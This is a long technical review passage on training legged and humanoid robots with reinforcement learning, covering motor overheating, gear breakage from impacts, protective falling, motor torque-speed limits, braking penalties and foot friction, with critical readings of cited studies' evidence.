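A policy without temperature inputs walks the same way whether its motors are cold or nearly at their limit, so it cannot use a cold motor's spare capacity for a hard climb or ease off when a motor is hot. The reward also treats a second of high torque as if it would last forever, which suits a robot on patrol but may discourage useful bursts such as the humanoid's cart-pulling. Ségas and colleagues suggest adding a separate program to slow the robot when the model predicts trouble.

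### How much a simple torque penalty achieves

Building and fitting a 13-node model takes work, so the team also tested a simpler alternative. They added a penalty on squared torque to the baseline and gave it the largest weight at which policies still learned to cross all the training terrains. The table gives the hottest steady-state temperature their model predicted for each policy in simulation, with a 5-kilogram payload, a speed of 1 metre per second and surroundings at 30 °C.

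| Policy | Hottest predicted motor |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 131 °C |
| Baseline with strong squared-torque penalty | 80 °C |
| Thermal reward, weight 0.2 | 72 °C |
| Thermal reward, weight 0.3 | 67 °C |

The thermal reward with a weight of 0.2 improved on the baseline by 59 degrees, and the torque penalty improved on it by 51. With a weight of 0.1, the thermal reward did worse than the torque penalty. Much of the baseline's excess heat evidently came from needless torque, which a crude penalty can remove. The Go2-W is a harder case for such a penalty because its cooler gait used more squared torque in total.

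The remaining 8 degrees could still determine whether a robot shuts down. When Ségas and colleagues put measurements from the real robot with its payload into the model, the predicted temperature of the hottest motor was 4.6 °C above the simulated average. The same gap would bring the hottest motor under the torque-penalty policy to about 85 °C, one degree below shutdown. This is only an estimate, because the paper reports no endurance run with that policy.

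The thermal reward made the robot follow its commanded speed slightly less accurately on stairs. In simulation, the policy with a weight of 0.2 had 18–19% more speed error than the baseline, an increase of about 0.02–0.03 metres per second when the command was 0.8. The torque penalty reduced accuracy by a similar amount, which suggests that using less torque in general causes the loss. On the uphill slope, the thermal policy ended up closer to its target than the baseline. With every policy, at least 99.7% of robots stayed upright and off their bellies.

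The Go2-W had a larger trade-off. Its cooler foot-lifting policy could not climb a staircase with 13-centimetre steps, although the team's other policy could. Matsuzawa and colleagues marked the stairs on the robot's map by hand so that it would switch policies there.

### Endurance on real robots

The Chinese team behind the A1 studies and Ségas and colleagues all compared a thermally trained policy with an ordinary one on hardware.

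| Test | Ordinary policy overheated after | Duration with thermal training | Why the longer run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, 3 kg, flat ground (Qian and colleagues) | About 7 minutes | About 27 minutes | Battery empty |
| A1, 3 kg, outdoor route of 650 m (Wan and colleagues) | About 5 minutes | About 13 minutes | Route complete |
| Go2, 5 kg, flat ground (Ségas and colleagues) | 19 minutes (1.1 km) | 174 minutes (10.0 km) | Battery empty |
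| Go2, no payload, factory circuit (Ségas and colleagues) | 111 minutes (6.2 km) | 193 minutes (11.2 km) | Battery empty |

None of the longer runs ended because of heat, so the motors could have lasted longer than these times. The methods can't be ranked from these rows because the robots, payloads and batteries differ, and because the A1 teams counted 60 °C as too hot, while the Go2 runs up to about 86 °C.

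The factory circuit was the most realistic of the Go2 tests. Each 239-metre lap included a steep staircase with steps about 19.5 centimetres high, a walkway, a gentle ramp and sharp turns. The thermal policy completed 47 laps, compared with 25 for the baseline, and the hottest motor under the thermal policy reached 64 °C. On the A1's outdoor route, which also had stairs, the single temperature-aware policy fell on the way down, while the residual version finished with every motor below 50 °C.

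Each policy had only one endurance run per condition, and the surrounding temperatures did not quite match. For the Go2 with a payload, the room was at 22 °C for the baseline and 26 °C for the thermal policy. On the factory circuit, the temperatures were 23 °C and 25 °C. In the thermal model, raising the surrounding temperature by 4 degrees raises the steady state by roughly 4 degrees, so the difference worked against the thermal policy and cannot explain its advantage. Qian and colleagues could not match the motors' starting temperatures outdoors. The Go2-W completed six autonomous runs of over an hour without overheating, but these took place in December at 7–13 °C, and the earlier runs that overheated took place in October at 25–27 °C, so the separate test at 28 °C is the fairer comparison.

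Lower torque also saved energy. With the payload, the Go2 drew 142 watts under the thermal policy and 244 under the baseline. At 244 watts, the same battery would have run out after about 100 minutes even if the motors had never overheated. The ninefold gain in endurance therefore depends partly on how poor the baseline's gait was, and a well-tuned torque penalty might have achieved much of that gain.

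### Cooling and posture in running humanoids

Engineers can also raise the limit with better cooling. In the one-node model, doubling the conductance g halves the steady-state temperature rise above the surroundings. On the larger version of the Open Ant robot, heat sinks kept the motors below their 80 °C cutoff in the stall test.

A more elaborate cooling system helped Lightning, a humanoid made by the phone company Honor, run a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2026. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) gives its time as 50 minutes and 26 seconds and reports that circulating liquid cooled its motors. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told the magazine that motors could already run short distances but that over longer ones "the cooling is the bottleneck". The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world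 record* reports that the coolant flowed at more than four litres per minute. If the coolant behaves like water, four litres per minute carries away about 280 watts for every degree it warms. Ségas and colleagues point out that liquid cooling adds weight, cost and power consumption. A policy that loads one joint too heavily would still waste part of the cooling capacity.

Another Beijing robot may have learned to run in a way that keeps its joints cooler. In August 2026, Tien Kung Omni won a 400-metre race in 45.66 seconds with its hands held high in front of its face. Its developers had designed a human-style arm swing, but the policy settled on this posture during training in simulation. In Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), the engineer Han Gang says that fast arm swings load the shoulder joints, which can overheat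 them and use more energy.

The physical part of this explanation is plausible even for such a short race, since Olaf's neck motor reached 100 °C in 40 seconds. Han gave no details of the reward or the simulator, so it is unclear whether heat shaped the posture during training. If the simulator did not model motor temperature, heat cannot have been the cause, although a penalty on torque or energy could have had the same effect. The posture may also have been faster or easier to balance.

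## Hard footfalls, falls and broken gears

A motor takes at least tens of seconds to overheat, but a hard landing can break a gear within a few milliseconds. The simulator leaves out this damage even though it happens well within a training episode.

### From the foot to the gear teeth

When a foot hits the ground at speed v and stops in time t, the average force on it is

F = m v / t

where m is the mass of the foot plus whatever part of the leg and body has to stop with it. A stiff leg on a hard floor stops in a few milliseconds. A rubber sole or a bending knee takes longer, and doubling the time halves the force.

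The force also applies a torque to the knee, and the knee's motor resists, largely through inertia. The motor turns many times for each turn of the joint, so with a gear ratio of N, its rotor resists a sudden joint movement as if its inertia were N² times as large. The gear teeth must transmit the torque that speeds up the rotor.

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) fitted a motor model to a small humanoid, with an effective inertia of 0.045 kg m² at the joint and a maximum torque of 4.1 newton-metres. If a landing changes the knee's speed by 2 radians per second in 10 milliseconds, accelerating the rotor takes 0.045 × 200 = 9 newton-metres, more than twice the motor's maximum. On a gear with a radius of 1 centimetre, that is a force of 900 newtons, roughly the weight of a 90-kilogram person, on one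 or two small teeth. Each tooth bends like a short beam, with the highest stress at its root. A large enough load snaps the tooth at once, while smaller repeated loads can start a crack, and Miner's rule adds up the damage from these repeated loads.

Simulators normally don't model the gear teeth in a joint. They represent the gearing as a ratio and the rotor as extra inertia. The torque limit applies only to the motor's output, while the physics engine makes contact forces as large as needed to keep bodies from sinking into each other. A simulated knee works equally well afterwards whether 9 or 900 newton-metres pass through it.

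The simulated peak force is also less reliable than the total momentum exchanged. Perfectly rigid bodies would stop instantly, so the stopping time t depends on how soft the engine makes its contacts and on the size of the time step. A penalty on peak force therefore depends partly on those settings.

### Knee gears in robot soccer

Haarnoja's team at Google DeepMind trained the Robotis OP3, a 51-centimetre, 3.5-kilogram humanoid, to play one-on-one soccer. They trained separate policies for scoring and for getting up, then combined them into one policy that played against earlier copies of itself. The real robot walked at 0.57 metres per second, nearly three times as fast as with the manufacturer's scripted gait, and got up in 0.93 seconds instead of 2.52.

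Highly dynamic gaits and kicks often broke gears in the knees. Haarnoja and colleagues attributed this to impacts between the foot and the ground or the ball. They added a penalty on the time integral of knee torque peaks above 5 newton-metres. A natural reading of this description is

penalty = ∫ max(|τ| − 5, 0) dt

where τ is the knee torque that MuJoCo calculates from the constraint forces. The simulated motor can't exceed 4.1 newton-metres, so the threshold mostly picks out impacts. An ordinary penalty on motor torque would miss them.

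The paper's supplement gives no formula for the penalty. It describes the term as the magnitude of the torque at the knees, with no threshold, and gives it a weight of 0.01. Without a threshold, the robot would also be penalized for standing with bent knees. Integrating the torque above a threshold has a drawback too, because a torque 10 newton-metres over the threshold for 10 milliseconds incurs the same penalty as one 20 newton-metres over it for 5 milliseconds, although the higher peak is more likely to break a gear tooth.

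The penalty's weight is small compared with the other rewards. If it applies to torque in newton-metres, a policy loses 0.1 points for each decision in which it exceeds the threshold by 10 newton-metres. Walking at 0.57 metres per second earns about 0.06 points per decision, and a goal earns 1,000. Even with discounting, a goal five seconds away is worth about 134 points. The penalty could therefore discourage stamping, but a harder kick would still increase the expected reward if it raised the chance of scoring by a small fraction of a percentage point. If such a weak penalty did protect the gears, much of the earlier damage was probably unnecessary, and gentler movements would have scored almost as well.

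It is uncertain whether the penalty protected the gears. Haarnoja and colleagues report that the new policies "rarely broke knee gears", but they don't give the number of breakages or hours of play before or after adding the penalty. If the gears had been breaking once every 10 hours on average, 10 hours without a breakage would happen by chance 37% of the time, and 30 hours without one 5% of the time.

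The team also did not test the effect of removing the penalty. Their reward experiments varied only the terms for forward speed and speed towards the ball. They made several other changes that could have protected the robots, including a reward for staying upright, a filter on the commands, rubber floor tiles and bumpers on the torso. A robot that falls less often probably breaks fewer gears. The physical explanation is sound and the penalty addresses the right load, but the paper cannot show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

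The torque penalty covered only the knees, and the hips continued to wear. The team modified the hip joints to spread loads and reduce fatigue breakages, but the robots' performance still fell quickly with use, mainly because the hips loosened or the joint sensors lost calibration. Training varied the joint angles by up to 2.9 degrees from their true values, but this only helps a policy cope with a badly calibrated robot.

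### Damage in other agile robots

A policy can complete a movement on hardware once and break the robot on a later attempt. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) describes a one-legged robot that performs front flips. A policy trained without a penalty on the load through the gears completed one flip. On the second trial, the landing fractured the central gear (the sun gear) of the ankle's gearbox, which ended the tests.

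Training with the penalty reduced the estimated peak landing torque from about 21 to 17 newton-metres and delayed the peak. With the exponent of 6 from the earlier gait example, the gear would survive about three and a half times as many landings after this 19% reduction. One fracture is too little evidence to estimate a failure rate, and the gear may have had a flaw or cracked during the first flip.

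Two Unitree G1 humanoids were damaged in the *ASAP* study, which tries to make the simulator match the real robot. *ASAP* records the real robot's movements and replays the same commands in simulation. It then trains a network to correct the commands until the simulated robot moves like the real one, and retrains the policy in the corrected simulator. If the real motors are too weak for a jump, the corrections weaken the simulated ones.

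The method worked for motion, reducing the average error in body position during a real kick from 61 to 50 millimetres. But the recordings contain positions and speeds, not motor temperature or the condition of the gears, so the method misses damage, as the transferability approach does.

Damage also limited the data. The team estimated that correcting all 23 joints would take more than 400 recorded clips, but the jumps and kicks overheated the motors and broke robots, so the team settled for 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints. They ran the policy 150 times, 30 for each of five movements. If those runs were most of the robots' use, a robot broke about once every 75 runs, but the robots probably did other testing too. *ASAP* attributes the failures to overheating during agile movement, so they are not clear evidence of broken gears. It suggests policies that account for damage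 as future work.

### Quieter footsteps

Several teams have reduced foot impacts to make robots quieter. A simple method is to penalise the speed of the foot at contact, since the force is proportional to it. *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (2025) reports that this made a four-legged Sony robot quieter than the company's commercial controllers did, but somewhat less robust. The leg's stiffness and load also affect the impact, since a stiff leg that carries the body's weight hits harder than a loose one at the same speed.

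Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QuietWalk*, penalised the force instead. They fitted a G1 with pressure-sensing insoles and trained a network to estimate the vertical force on each foot from the joints' positions, speeds and accelerations. The network also had to satisfy the equations of motion, which cut its errors on real data by 82–86% compared with a network trained on the measurements alone. They then used the estimates to train a walking policy with the penalty

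α (f_L² + f_R²)

where f_L and f_R are the forces on the left and right feet. They began with a small α and raised it gradually, to avoid degenerate solutions. The racing cars that stood still to avoid walls had found one of these.

At 1.2 metres per second on four kinds of floor, the real robot's average noise fell by 7.2 decibels (about 81% in sound power) and its peak noise by 5.0 decibels (about 68%). Hu and colleagues cite reducing wear as a reason for softer steps, and a quieter footfall probably loads the gears less. But sound also depends on the sole and the floor, and a robot could walk quietly in a deep crouch that overheats its knees.

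The force penalty has two weaknesses as a measure of damage. First, it includes the robot's ordinary weight. Even with no impact, the penalty for standing on one foot is twice the penalty for standing on two, because W² is twice 2 × (W/2)². Second, the insoles took only 50 readings per second. A peak lasting 5 milliseconds would fall between readings about three times out of four, so the network may have had few examples of the sharpest impacts.

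### Why walking policies fall badly

Training for walking usually ends the episode when the robot falls, which discourages falling and saves computation. Any penalty for the fall is a fixed amount, and no rewards follow. A robot that lands on its head at full speed therefore gets the same score as one that lowers itself gently onto its side, so training doesn't teach the policy to land gently when a fall is unavoidable.

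Letting the episode continue after a fall does not solve this by itself. In the last stage of the soccer training, the robot could get up and play on, and it lost a fixed number of points for each moment on the ground. It lost the same number of points for a hard fall as for a soft one if it got up equally fast. A harder fall would score better if it left the robot in a position to get up sooner.

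Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pushed a simulated G1 with forces of up to 750 newtons and disabled individual joints. An ordinary standing and walking policy produced larger contact forces than holding a fixed pose, and the joints hit their end stops harder. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, found much the same in more than 5,000 simulated falls of the same robot. The largest contact force averaged 4,036 newtons when the walking policy kept running and 3,132 newtons when the robot held its standing pose. A policy that keeps trying to walk during a fall may thrash the robot's limbs into the ground, so switching it off and holding a fixed pose is a simple first improvement.

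### Scoring a fall by its worst blow

Kumar, Ha and Liu (2017), in *Learning a Unified Control Policy for Safe Falling*, trained a policy to choose which part of the robot should touch the ground next, where and when. Most reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. Their objective instead follows the largest impulse, which is force multiplied by its duration:

V(s) = min over a of max( g(s, a), V(s′) )

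Here g is the impulse from the next contact, and V(s′) is the largest impulse still to come if the robot acts as well as possible afterwards. Each contact received a reward of 1/(1 + impulse), and training maximised the smallest reward in the fall.

Judging a fall by its largest impulse or by the sum of its impulses can change which fall is best. In one test, a slower planning method had the robot land on its hands, with an impulse of 0.58. The learned policy had it land on its knees first, with an impulse of 0.53, and then on its hands, with 0.20. The policy's largest impulse was smaller, but its total, 0.73, was larger. The maximum is the better measure if a single impact could break a part, while material fatigue builds up over every impact.

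The team tried two of the falls on a real humanoid 35 centimetres tall. Its peak head acceleration decreased from 5.7 to 2.9 g in one fall and from 6.4 to 2.3 g in the other. The robot lacked the sensors needed to run the policy, so it replayed poses from a simulated fall, and the experimenters pushed it by hand. The results, from three trials per condition, are good evidence that the planned movements soften a fall, but not that the policy can adapt to an unexpected one. The method also covered only falls straight forwards or backwards.

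### Which parts to protect

A 1,000-newton blow may be harmless to a robot's thigh and ruin the camera in its head. *SafeFall* therefore gives each part i a sensitivity weight wᵢ. The weight is 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. Leaving out details, the contact penalty is

average of xᵢ + 0.3 × largest xᵢ

where xᵢ = wᵢ max(fᵢ − mᵢg, 0), fᵢ is the contact force on the part and mᵢg is the part's own weight. Further penalties cover the forces and torques inside the joints, since a blow to the elbow can break the shoulder.

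The average covers only the parts in contact, which encourages the robot to spread the load but could also be exploited. If one part takes a blow of 3,000 and two others barely touch the ground, the average falls from 3,000 to about 1,000, although the blow is just as hard. The term for the largest value limits how much the policy can gain this way. The results suggest that the policy did not rely on this exploit, because the peak forces also fell.

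Shi and colleagues found an exploit in an early version of their reward. They gave the robot points for bracing with its arms, as people do, and it learned to push its arms straight against the ground. They judged that this would probably break the joints of a real robot, because a straight arm stops the body over a very short distance. The average force needed to stop a mass m moving at speed v over a distance d is roughly mv²/(2d), so stopping 15 kilograms moving at 2 metres per second takes about 3,000 newtons over 1 centimetre, but 300 newtons over 10 centimetres. Their final reward prescribed no posture and penalised contact forces, large torques and joints that hit their end stops. The robot then learned to form a triangle with its bent arms, which spread the load over several joints, though its joints still hit their end stops somewhat harder than when it held a fixed pose.

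Penalties like these depend on contact forces, which the engine can get badly wrong. In *SafeFall*, the simplified shapes of neighbouring parts overlapped slightly, and the engine calculated enormous forces that no real robot would experience. Meng and colleagues excluded contacts between neighbouring parts and used the forces in the joints instead. *Robot Crash Course* (Strauch, Müller and colleagues, 2025) limited contact forces to 10,000 newtons during training to keep the calculation stable. The limit prevents false values from dominating the reward, but it also means that a correctly simulated blow of 30,000 newtons gets the same penalty as one of 10,000.

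Most damage to the two-legged robot used by Strauch's team at Disney Research had occurred at the head, followed by the shoulders and elbows, so the team gave the head a weight of 4, the shoulders 3, the elbows 2 and everything else 1. The penalty squares the weighted force, so a given force on the head counts 16 times as much as the same force on a leg. In a separate test, the team raised the penalty weight for a battery pack on the robot's back. This reduced the minimum force on the battery in the worst 5% of falls from 3,322 newtons to 811, but the robot ended up further from the pose that the user had requested.

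### Simulated forces and real falls

Reported improvements depend heavily on the comparison. *SafeFall*'s headline reductions of 68% in peak contact force and 78% in peak joint torque are relative to a walking policy that stays active during the fall. *Damping mode*, in which the joints go limp but resist fast movement, is a fairer comparison because it is simple and already does better than the walking policy. The table gives average peaks over the simulated falls.

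| Response to a fall (*SafeFall*, simulated G1) | Contact force | Joint torque | Falls or contacts affecting head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking policy keeps running | 4,036 N | 613 N m | 99% |
| Robot holds its standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N m | 82% |
| Damping mode | 3,138 N | 304 N m | 56% |
| Protective policy | 1,279 N | 132 N m | 0.7% |

Compared with damping mode, the protective policy reduced the contact force by 59% and the joint torque by 57%. Without further training, it also halved the contact force when the robot fell while using a different walking controller.

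The most heavily loaded joint still experienced 2.47 times its maximum rated torque. Meng and colleagues consider this safe because actuators can often withstand brief peaks of three to five times their continuous rating. But a motor's continuous rating is usually well below its maximum, so an actuator that can withstand those peaks may not withstand 2.47 times its maximum rating.

On a real G1, the team used motion capture to measure the largest impulse within any 100 milliseconds of a fall. It dropped 22%, from 367 newton-seconds in damping mode to 286. This is close to the 18% reduction in impulse in simulation, but it does not confirm the much larger reduction in force. In any fall, the ground has to remove all of the robot's downward momentum, and a good fall mainly reduces the force by spreading this over more time. The absolute values are also puzzling, because a robot of about 35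 kilograms moving at 4 metres per second has a momentum of only 140 newton-seconds. Force sensors on the parts that hit the ground would give a more direct test.

A simpler test is whether the robot still works after falling. Strauch and colleagues pushed their 16-kilogram robot over with a stick and had it land in ten different poses. The same robot was used for every fall and showed no noticeable damage. This is encouraging, but if it fell only ten times, even a robot with a 26% chance of breaking in each fall would have a 5% chance of surviving them all. They also did not report a matching series of unprotected falls, some of which might have been harmless too.

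Padding can reduce impact forces whatever the policy does. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combined soft protectors with a policy that turns the robot so that the protected areas land first. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable solution, so the team trained the policy to imitate example falls. The robot fell repeatedly without structural damage. It is hard to tell how much the policy contributed because the robot also had protectors, but the combined result matters more to an owner than the contribution of either part.

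*SafeFall* works only on flat or nearly flat ground, although Meng and colleagues note that falls on stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) trains a policy with vision to soften falls on varied terrain and then stand up again. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) combines preventing falls, softening them and recovering in one policy. Training recovery together with falling encourages the policy to land in a pose the robot can get up from. The training still needs a separate penalty for hard impacts, because a simulated robot's gears stay intact however hard it lands.

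## Motor strength, braking and grip that exceed the real limits

Some policies depend on forces that the real robot can't produce, because the simulated motors pull harder, the joints brake harder or the feet grip better than the real ones. Most of these exploits come from a limit that is missing or set too high. Hardware trials usually reveal them quickly, and engineers have made much more progress in correcting them than in modelling wear.

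### Less torque at higher speed

A spinning motor also acts as a generator. Its rotation produces a voltage, the *back-EMF*, which opposes the supply and grows with speed. Only the remaining voltage can drive current through the windings, and the current produces the torque. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, write this balance as

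V = (R/Kₜ) τ + ω/Kᵥ

where V is the voltage applied to the motor, R the resistance of the windings, τ the torque and ω the speed. Kₜ is the torque per ampere and Kᵥ the speed per volt. If V is the full supply voltage, the equation gives the largest torque available at each speed. This torque falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the speed where the back-EMF equals the supply voltage. At low speeds a separate peak limit applies, which protects the windings from burning out. The resulting torque–speed curve is flat at first and then slopes down from a bend called the *knee point*.

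Robot description files usually give each joint one torque limit and one speed limit, so the simulated joint can produce full torque up to its top speed. *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives more realistic figures for the knee motor of the Unitree G1 humanoid. The motor can produce 111 newton-metres up to 14.5 radians per second, and its torque then falls, reaching zero at 22.7 radians per second. At 20 radians per second it can produce only about 37 newton-metres (730 watts), a third of what a constant limit would allow.

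Policies use this extra torque when the task requires it. Shin and colleagues trained a policy without the motor limits for Hound, a 45-kilogram four-legged robot, and then tested it in a simulator that imposed them. Below 3 metres per second the policy's reward did not drop, because its torques were already within the limits. From 4 metres per second its reward did drop, so a test at walking speed would not have revealed the problem. The real Hound ran at 6.5 metres per second on a treadmill with a policy trained under the limits. Training under the limits does not fully explain that speed, because the team also rewarded a symmetrical gait and redesigned the feet, which cut the mass of each lower leg to 38% of its original value. Without the gait reward, the policy had loaded one side more heavily, and a single saturated motor limited the whole robot's performance.

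### A learned motor model that was still too strong

Engineers can train a neural network to imitate a motor instead of writing down the motor's equations. Hwangbo and colleagues popularised this method in 2019. They recorded how real joints responded to commands, trained a network to predict the torque, and used the network as the simulated motor. An *actuator network* like this can reproduce effects that are hard to describe with equations, such as those of the springs in the joints of the four-legged robot ANYmal.

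The network is reliable only for movements like those in its training data. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) used such a network to train ANYmal to jump over gaps and climb onto boxes. They found that it allowed high torque at maximum speed, which a real electric motor cannot deliver. The recordings probably contained few fast, heavily loaded movements, and nothing in the network enforces the voltage balance. The team therefore capped the network's torque output with a limit that falls linearly with speed.

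The limits were conservative. The real robot could and did produce more torque than the policy had experienced in training. The strict limits still left the robot enough strength to jump a 0.6-metre gap and climb a 0.55-metre box.

In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) chose an even simpler safe limit for the Booster T1 humanoid. They measured the torque–speed curves of its motors and used the knee point of each curve as a constant limit on both torque and speed. For the robot's knee joints, these limits are 60 newton-metres and 12.57 radians per second. The motor can produce every combination of torque and speed within these limits, but the limits also exclude some combinations it can produce, such as high speed with low torque. The T1 ran at up to 2 metres per second, and its hips and knees moved much as they had in simulation. Chen and colleagues did not train a policy with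 ordinary limits for comparison, so it is unknown how much the measured curves contributed.

At very high speeds, even the sloping line is too generous. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, split the motor's voltage into two parts at right angles, v_q and v_d. The torque-producing current depends on v_q. The simple model assumes that v_d is zero, but it grows with both speed and current, and the two share one supply:

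v_d² + v_q² ≤ (0.95 V / √3)²

where V is the supply voltage. If v_d takes up 60% of the limit, only 80% is left for v_q. The back-EMF already uses most of v_q at high speed, so even a modest loss can cut the torque considerably. The model also includes magnetic saturation, the tendency of a motor's iron core to yield less extra torque per ampere at high currents.

| Limit in the simulator | Main error |
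|---|---|
| Highest torque and highest speed as separate constants | Allows full torque at top speed |
| Constants taken from the knee point (Chen and colleagues) | Excludes fast movement with low torque |
| Straight line sloping down with speed (Rudin and colleagues, Shin and colleagues) | Allows slightly too much torque near top speed |
| Curve that includes both voltages (Tao and colleagues) | Needs more measurements of the motor |

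Tao and colleagues used their model to train BlackPanther2, a 36.5-kilogram four-legged robot. It reached 13.2 metres per second on a treadmill and 11.65 outdoors, which they believe is a record for a four-legged robot. In an ablation study, which removes one part of a method at a time, the top speed was 12.4 metres per second with the full model, 11.7 with the simplified motor model and 11.0 with no torque–speed limit. The robot was faster when trained with tighter limits, presumably because the policies did not rely on torque that the motors could not supply. There is only one figure per method, so chance variation in training could explain some of the 0.7-metre-per-second differences, but the order is as expected from the physics.

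### Braking a joint

A motor brakes a joint when its torque opposes the movement, as when the knees bend to cushion a landing. The mechanical power P = τω is then negative, and the motor works as a generator. Some of the absorbed energy heats the windings, and the rest can flow back into the robot's power supply as current. If the current or voltage rises too far, protective circuits shut the motor down.

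A torque–speed limit alone does not prevent this. The back-EMF helps a motor to brake, so it can often produce more torque against the movement than with it. In *OmniXtreme*, the limit for the G1's knee motor is 131 newton-metres when braking and 111 when driving. Wang and colleagues therefore added a separate penalty for hard braking at the knees:

penalty = 10 × Σ ( max(0, −P − 150) / 500 )²

where Σ adds up the two knees and P is in watts. Braking at up to 150 watts is free. Suppose a 35-kilogram robot lands and its body sinks half a metre, and the knees absorb all of the energy evenly over 0.2 seconds. Each knee then brakes at about 430 watts, and the penalty is 6.3 points per step. Perfect imitation of the intended movement earns at most 5, so the policy has a strong reason to spread the braking over more time or more joints.

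The penalty measures power, but the circuits may react to current, which depends mainly on torque. A knee that brakes with its full 131 newton-metres at 1 radian per second absorbs only 131 watts and incurs no penalty. The penalty works best against fast, hard braking, which returns the most energy.

### Flips and handsprings on a real humanoid

*OmniXtreme* provides some of the best hardware evidence for these corrections. Wang and colleagues trained a policy to imitate a large library of human movements. They then froze it and trained a second network to correct its commands in a simulator with torque–speed limits, joint friction, stronger disturbances and the braking penalty. To see which additions mattered, they introduced them in stages and ran the resulting policies on a real G1.

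| Skill | First policy alone | With motor limits | Plus wider randomisation | Plus braking penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Unstable | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Breakdancing | Unstable | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
| Acrobatics | Consistent failure | Unstable | Failures mainly from power protection | Stable |

Motor limits were enough for flips, which need a brief burst of near-maximum effort, but acrobatic landings also needed the braking penalty. The table is coarse because the team gave each stage a verdict instead of a success count. It lists the final policy's acrobatics as stable, although 3 of 15 attempts failed in the main evaluation. Across all 24 movements, the policy succeeded in 143 of 157 attempts, or 91%.

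Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026) adopted the same penalty, with the same 150-watt threshold, for much gentler tasks in *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*. Their system, developed at Apple, lets a G1 walk, crouch, crawl, push boxes and sit on chairs in homes it has never seen. They explain that the penalty stops policies from exploiting the simulator's torque clipping and tripping the real robot's overcurrent protection, particularly during deep crouches and sitting.

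*Torque clipping* means that the simulator cuts any excessive demand down to the limit, but it does not penalise the policy for making the demand. If the policy demands 300 newton-metres at the knee, the simulator supplies the maximum, and the policy can learn to count on full braking torque at any moment. On a real robot, the same demand may shut the motor down. This is one plausible reading of the paper's explanation, since the paper describes no particular policy that behaved this way. The paper's ablations test the training rooms, the motion planner and the depth camera, but not the penalty. The robot succeeded in 91% of 360 real trials, which shows that the penalty is compatible with useful behaviour but not that the robot needed it.

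### One battery for all the motors

Limits on individual joints don't account for the battery that the joints share. Six of the G1's leg motors are the same type as the knee motor. At the knee point of its torque-speed curve, each can deliver 111 N·m × 14.5 rad/s, or about 1,600 watts, so a simulator with correct limits for each motor would let the six deliver nearly 10 kilowatts together. The battery would have to supply that power plus the heat losses.

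A battery's voltage also sags as the current rises. A motor's top speed is proportional to the supply voltage, so a 10% sag lowers it by 10%. A sprint that requires high torque from every leg at once can therefore reduce the available torque when the robot needs it most. A simulator that holds the voltage constant does not reproduce this effect, however detailed its motor model. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work that includes the battery's voltage in the simulation, but their own limits use a fixed value.

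The remaining failures in *OmniXtreme* fit this explanation. Most occurred during violent landings, when overcurrent, power limits or low battery voltage triggered the robot's protection. The policy tracked the same movements reliably in simulation. Wang and colleagues conclude that simulators need to model how torque, speed, current and battery voltage are linked, which they consider difficult to do accurately.

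### Grip on the ground

A foot can push sideways only as hard as friction allows. If fₙ is the force pressing it onto the ground and fₜ the sideways force, it holds as long as

fₜ ≤ μ fₙ

where μ is the friction coefficient. All the permitted forces lie inside a cone around the vertical, the *friction cone*, and a foot that would need a force outside it slips. With μ = 0.6, the total force can lean at most 31 degrees from the vertical.

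Friction limits how fast a running robot can turn. A robot that runs at speed v and turns at rate ω needs a sideways acceleration of vω, which can't exceed μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Tao and colleagues used this relation to choose the commands for BlackPanther2. At 12 metres per second, turning at 1 radian per second would take a friction coefficient of about 1.2. On a floor with μ = 0.6, the robot could turn only half as fast at that speed. A simulator with too much grip would reward the sharper turn, but the real robot would slide when it attempted it.

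Policies can also learn bad gaits if training does too little to discourage slipping. Sliding a foot into place takes less effort than lifting it, and a simulated sole never wears through. Tao, Chen, Shin and the Apple team all penalise the horizontal speed of any foot touching the ground. Chen and colleagues also penalise contacts whose horizontal force is more than five times the vertical force. Ordinary friction cannot produce such a force, so the foot has probably hit the side of an obstacle.

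The evolved soft robots vibrated across the floor, and legged robots have a milder version of this problem. Rudin and colleagues report that policies rewarded for holding a constant speed tend to take many small steps, which keep the body steady. Engineers usually correct this by also rewarding how long each foot stays in the air or how high it rises. Rudin's team instead rewarded the robot for being at its destination at the end of the episode. This let its speed vary along the way, and it took larger, smoother steps without those extra rewards.

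The simulator used for Hound treats contacts as hard and does not reproduce the way a real foot can bounce as it lands. Shin and colleagues penalised the foot's vertical speed in the last step before contact to reduce bouncing, rather than adding it to the simulation.

Hu and colleagues at Apple saw two opposite failures on real floors. Policies trained without slippery surfaces slid when they slowed down or turned on dusty wood and smooth laminate. On thick carpet, where the feet sank 1–2 centimetres, policies trained only on rigid ground responded as if the robot were tipping over and kept shuffling its feet. Training on surfaces with varied friction and softness, together with the slip penalty, corrected both failures.

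### Friction inside the joint

Seals, bearings and gears also resist movement. *Viscous friction* grows with speed, while *static friction* has to be overcome before the joint moves at all. *OmniXtreme* subtracts both from the motor's torque:

τ_applied = τ_motor − ( μₛ tanh(v / v₀) + μ_d v )

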